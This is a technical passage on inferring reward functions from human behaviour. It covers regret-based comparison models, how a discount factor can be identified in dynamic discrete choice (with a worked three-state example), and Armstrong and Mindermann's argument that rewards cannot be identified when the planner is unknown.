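Suppose judges compare regret but an analyst assumes they compare returns. The analyst will infer that the reward is the negative regret plus some constant. Negative regret is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V. So if episodes never end, the inferred reward gives the right policy in the original environment but may give a wrong one elsewhere.

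The researchers also collected comparisons from people online, using a delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted these answers better than the return model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when the judge is less expert than the agent.

### An unknown discount factor

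The formula for a soft-optimal agent gives a compatible reward for every discount factor, so demonstrations alone carry no information about γ. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study the case where an action is known to have the same immediate reward in two states. They mention a US drug insurance plan in which patients pay 25% of additional costs until their yearly spending reaches $2,510, then the full price up to $5,726. Below the threshold, a prescription costs the patient the same at any level of spending, but near the threshold it brings the higher price closer. Patients who cut back before reaching the threshold show that they care about later costs.

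In one of the paper's numerical examples, there are three states and two actions. A reference action, whose reward is set to zero everywhere, moves the agent from states 1 and 2 to state 2 and keeps it in state 3. The other action has these properties:

| State | Probability of choosing it | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 48% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
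| 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Its reward is the same in states 1 and 2, so there are three unknowns (that reward, the reward in state 3, and γ) and three observed log odds.

With λ = 1, the value of each state minus the discounted value after the reference action is −log π(reference action), which is 0.693 in states 1 and 3 and 0.654 in state 2. Solving for the values gives

V(3) − V(1) = 0.039γ/(1 − γ).

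The log odds of the other action are 0.080 higher in state 1 than in state 2. Since the immediate reward is the same, the difference must come from the future, where starting in state 1 moves a quarter of the probability from state 1 to state 3. Therefore

0.25γ[V(3) − V(1)] = 0.0098γ²/(1 − γ) = 0.080.

The middle expression rises steadily from zero as γ increases, so there is exactly one solution, γ = 0.90.

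The usual rank condition requires a nonzero coefficient on γ in the expansion around γ = 0. Here the expansion begins with γ², so the condition fails even though the data identify the discount factor. In another of the paper's examples, the condition holds, but discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the data. The slope at γ = 0 need not show how many solutions a nonlinear system has elsewhere, whereas one rank check is enough to test uniqueness in a linear system because its coefficients are the same everywhere.

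Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, the equation given by a pair of states with equal rewards is satisfied by only finitely many discount factors below any limit less than 1. If repeating the reference action ρ times erases the effects of the initial choice on the state, the equation is a polynomial in the discount factor with at most ρ solutions. Another pair of states with equal rewards gives a second equation, which may rule out the false solutions.

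### Goals and irrational planning

In the most general problem, the whole response model is unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the person's policy and environment perfectly.

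If the way people answer is also unknown, any reward function fits, because some planner produces the observed policy from it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. As with a separate default for every pair, the unknowns have too few constraints. Behaviour shows the planner's output for one reward function but not for any other. Observing the person in more environments doesn't solve this.

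Suppose somebody stays on the sofa every evening. All of these explanations predict it:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Exercise is worth more than rest | Gives in to short-term comfort |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
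| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows a habit |

The choice between them doesn't affect predictions about tomorrow evening, but it matters for an assistant trying to pursue the person's goals better than the person does. Whatever policy the assistant adopts, its shortfall under a reward R plus its shortfall under −R equals the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one shortfall is at least half that gap.

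Armstrong and Mindermann find that the strange explanations are not complicated, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program. Every explanation generates the policy in one simple step, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanations in the last three rows add only a few lines to that program. Reversing the sign of both a plausible reward and the planner's response to it also adds very little, and it turns a person's goals into their opposite.

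Simplicity favours the strange explanations only if the plausible one is also substantially longer than the policy's shortest program, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a plausible explanation must contain a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the policy contains much of this detail too. The shortest program for human behaviour might itself consist of goals and a flawed method of pursuing them, in which case the plausible explanation would be about as short as any. The sign reversal is harder to dismiss, because whether the original or the reversed version is shorter may depend on the programming language.

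Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the reward. They call these assumptions normative because observation cannot supply them. For example, assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would exclude the third row of the table, but not the second. A critic can usually adjust a strange explanation to satisfy each new rule. Assuming a specific family of planners is more effective, provided the true planner belongs to it. If the temperature is unknown, we lose only the scale of the reward, and an unknown discount factor may leave just a few candidates.

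Another approach is to study how people plan in tasks where their rewards are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that used such tasks to infer people's temperatures or their mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. Another study estimated drivers' skill using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that if winning a game is worth 1 to the player serving and losing is worth 0, the player's behaviour can help to reveal their beliefs. Each such task shows the planner's output for one more reward function. An analyst can then test a model of the planner by predicting behaviour in further tasks with known rewards. Applying the model where rewards are unknown still requires assuming that people plan the same way there.
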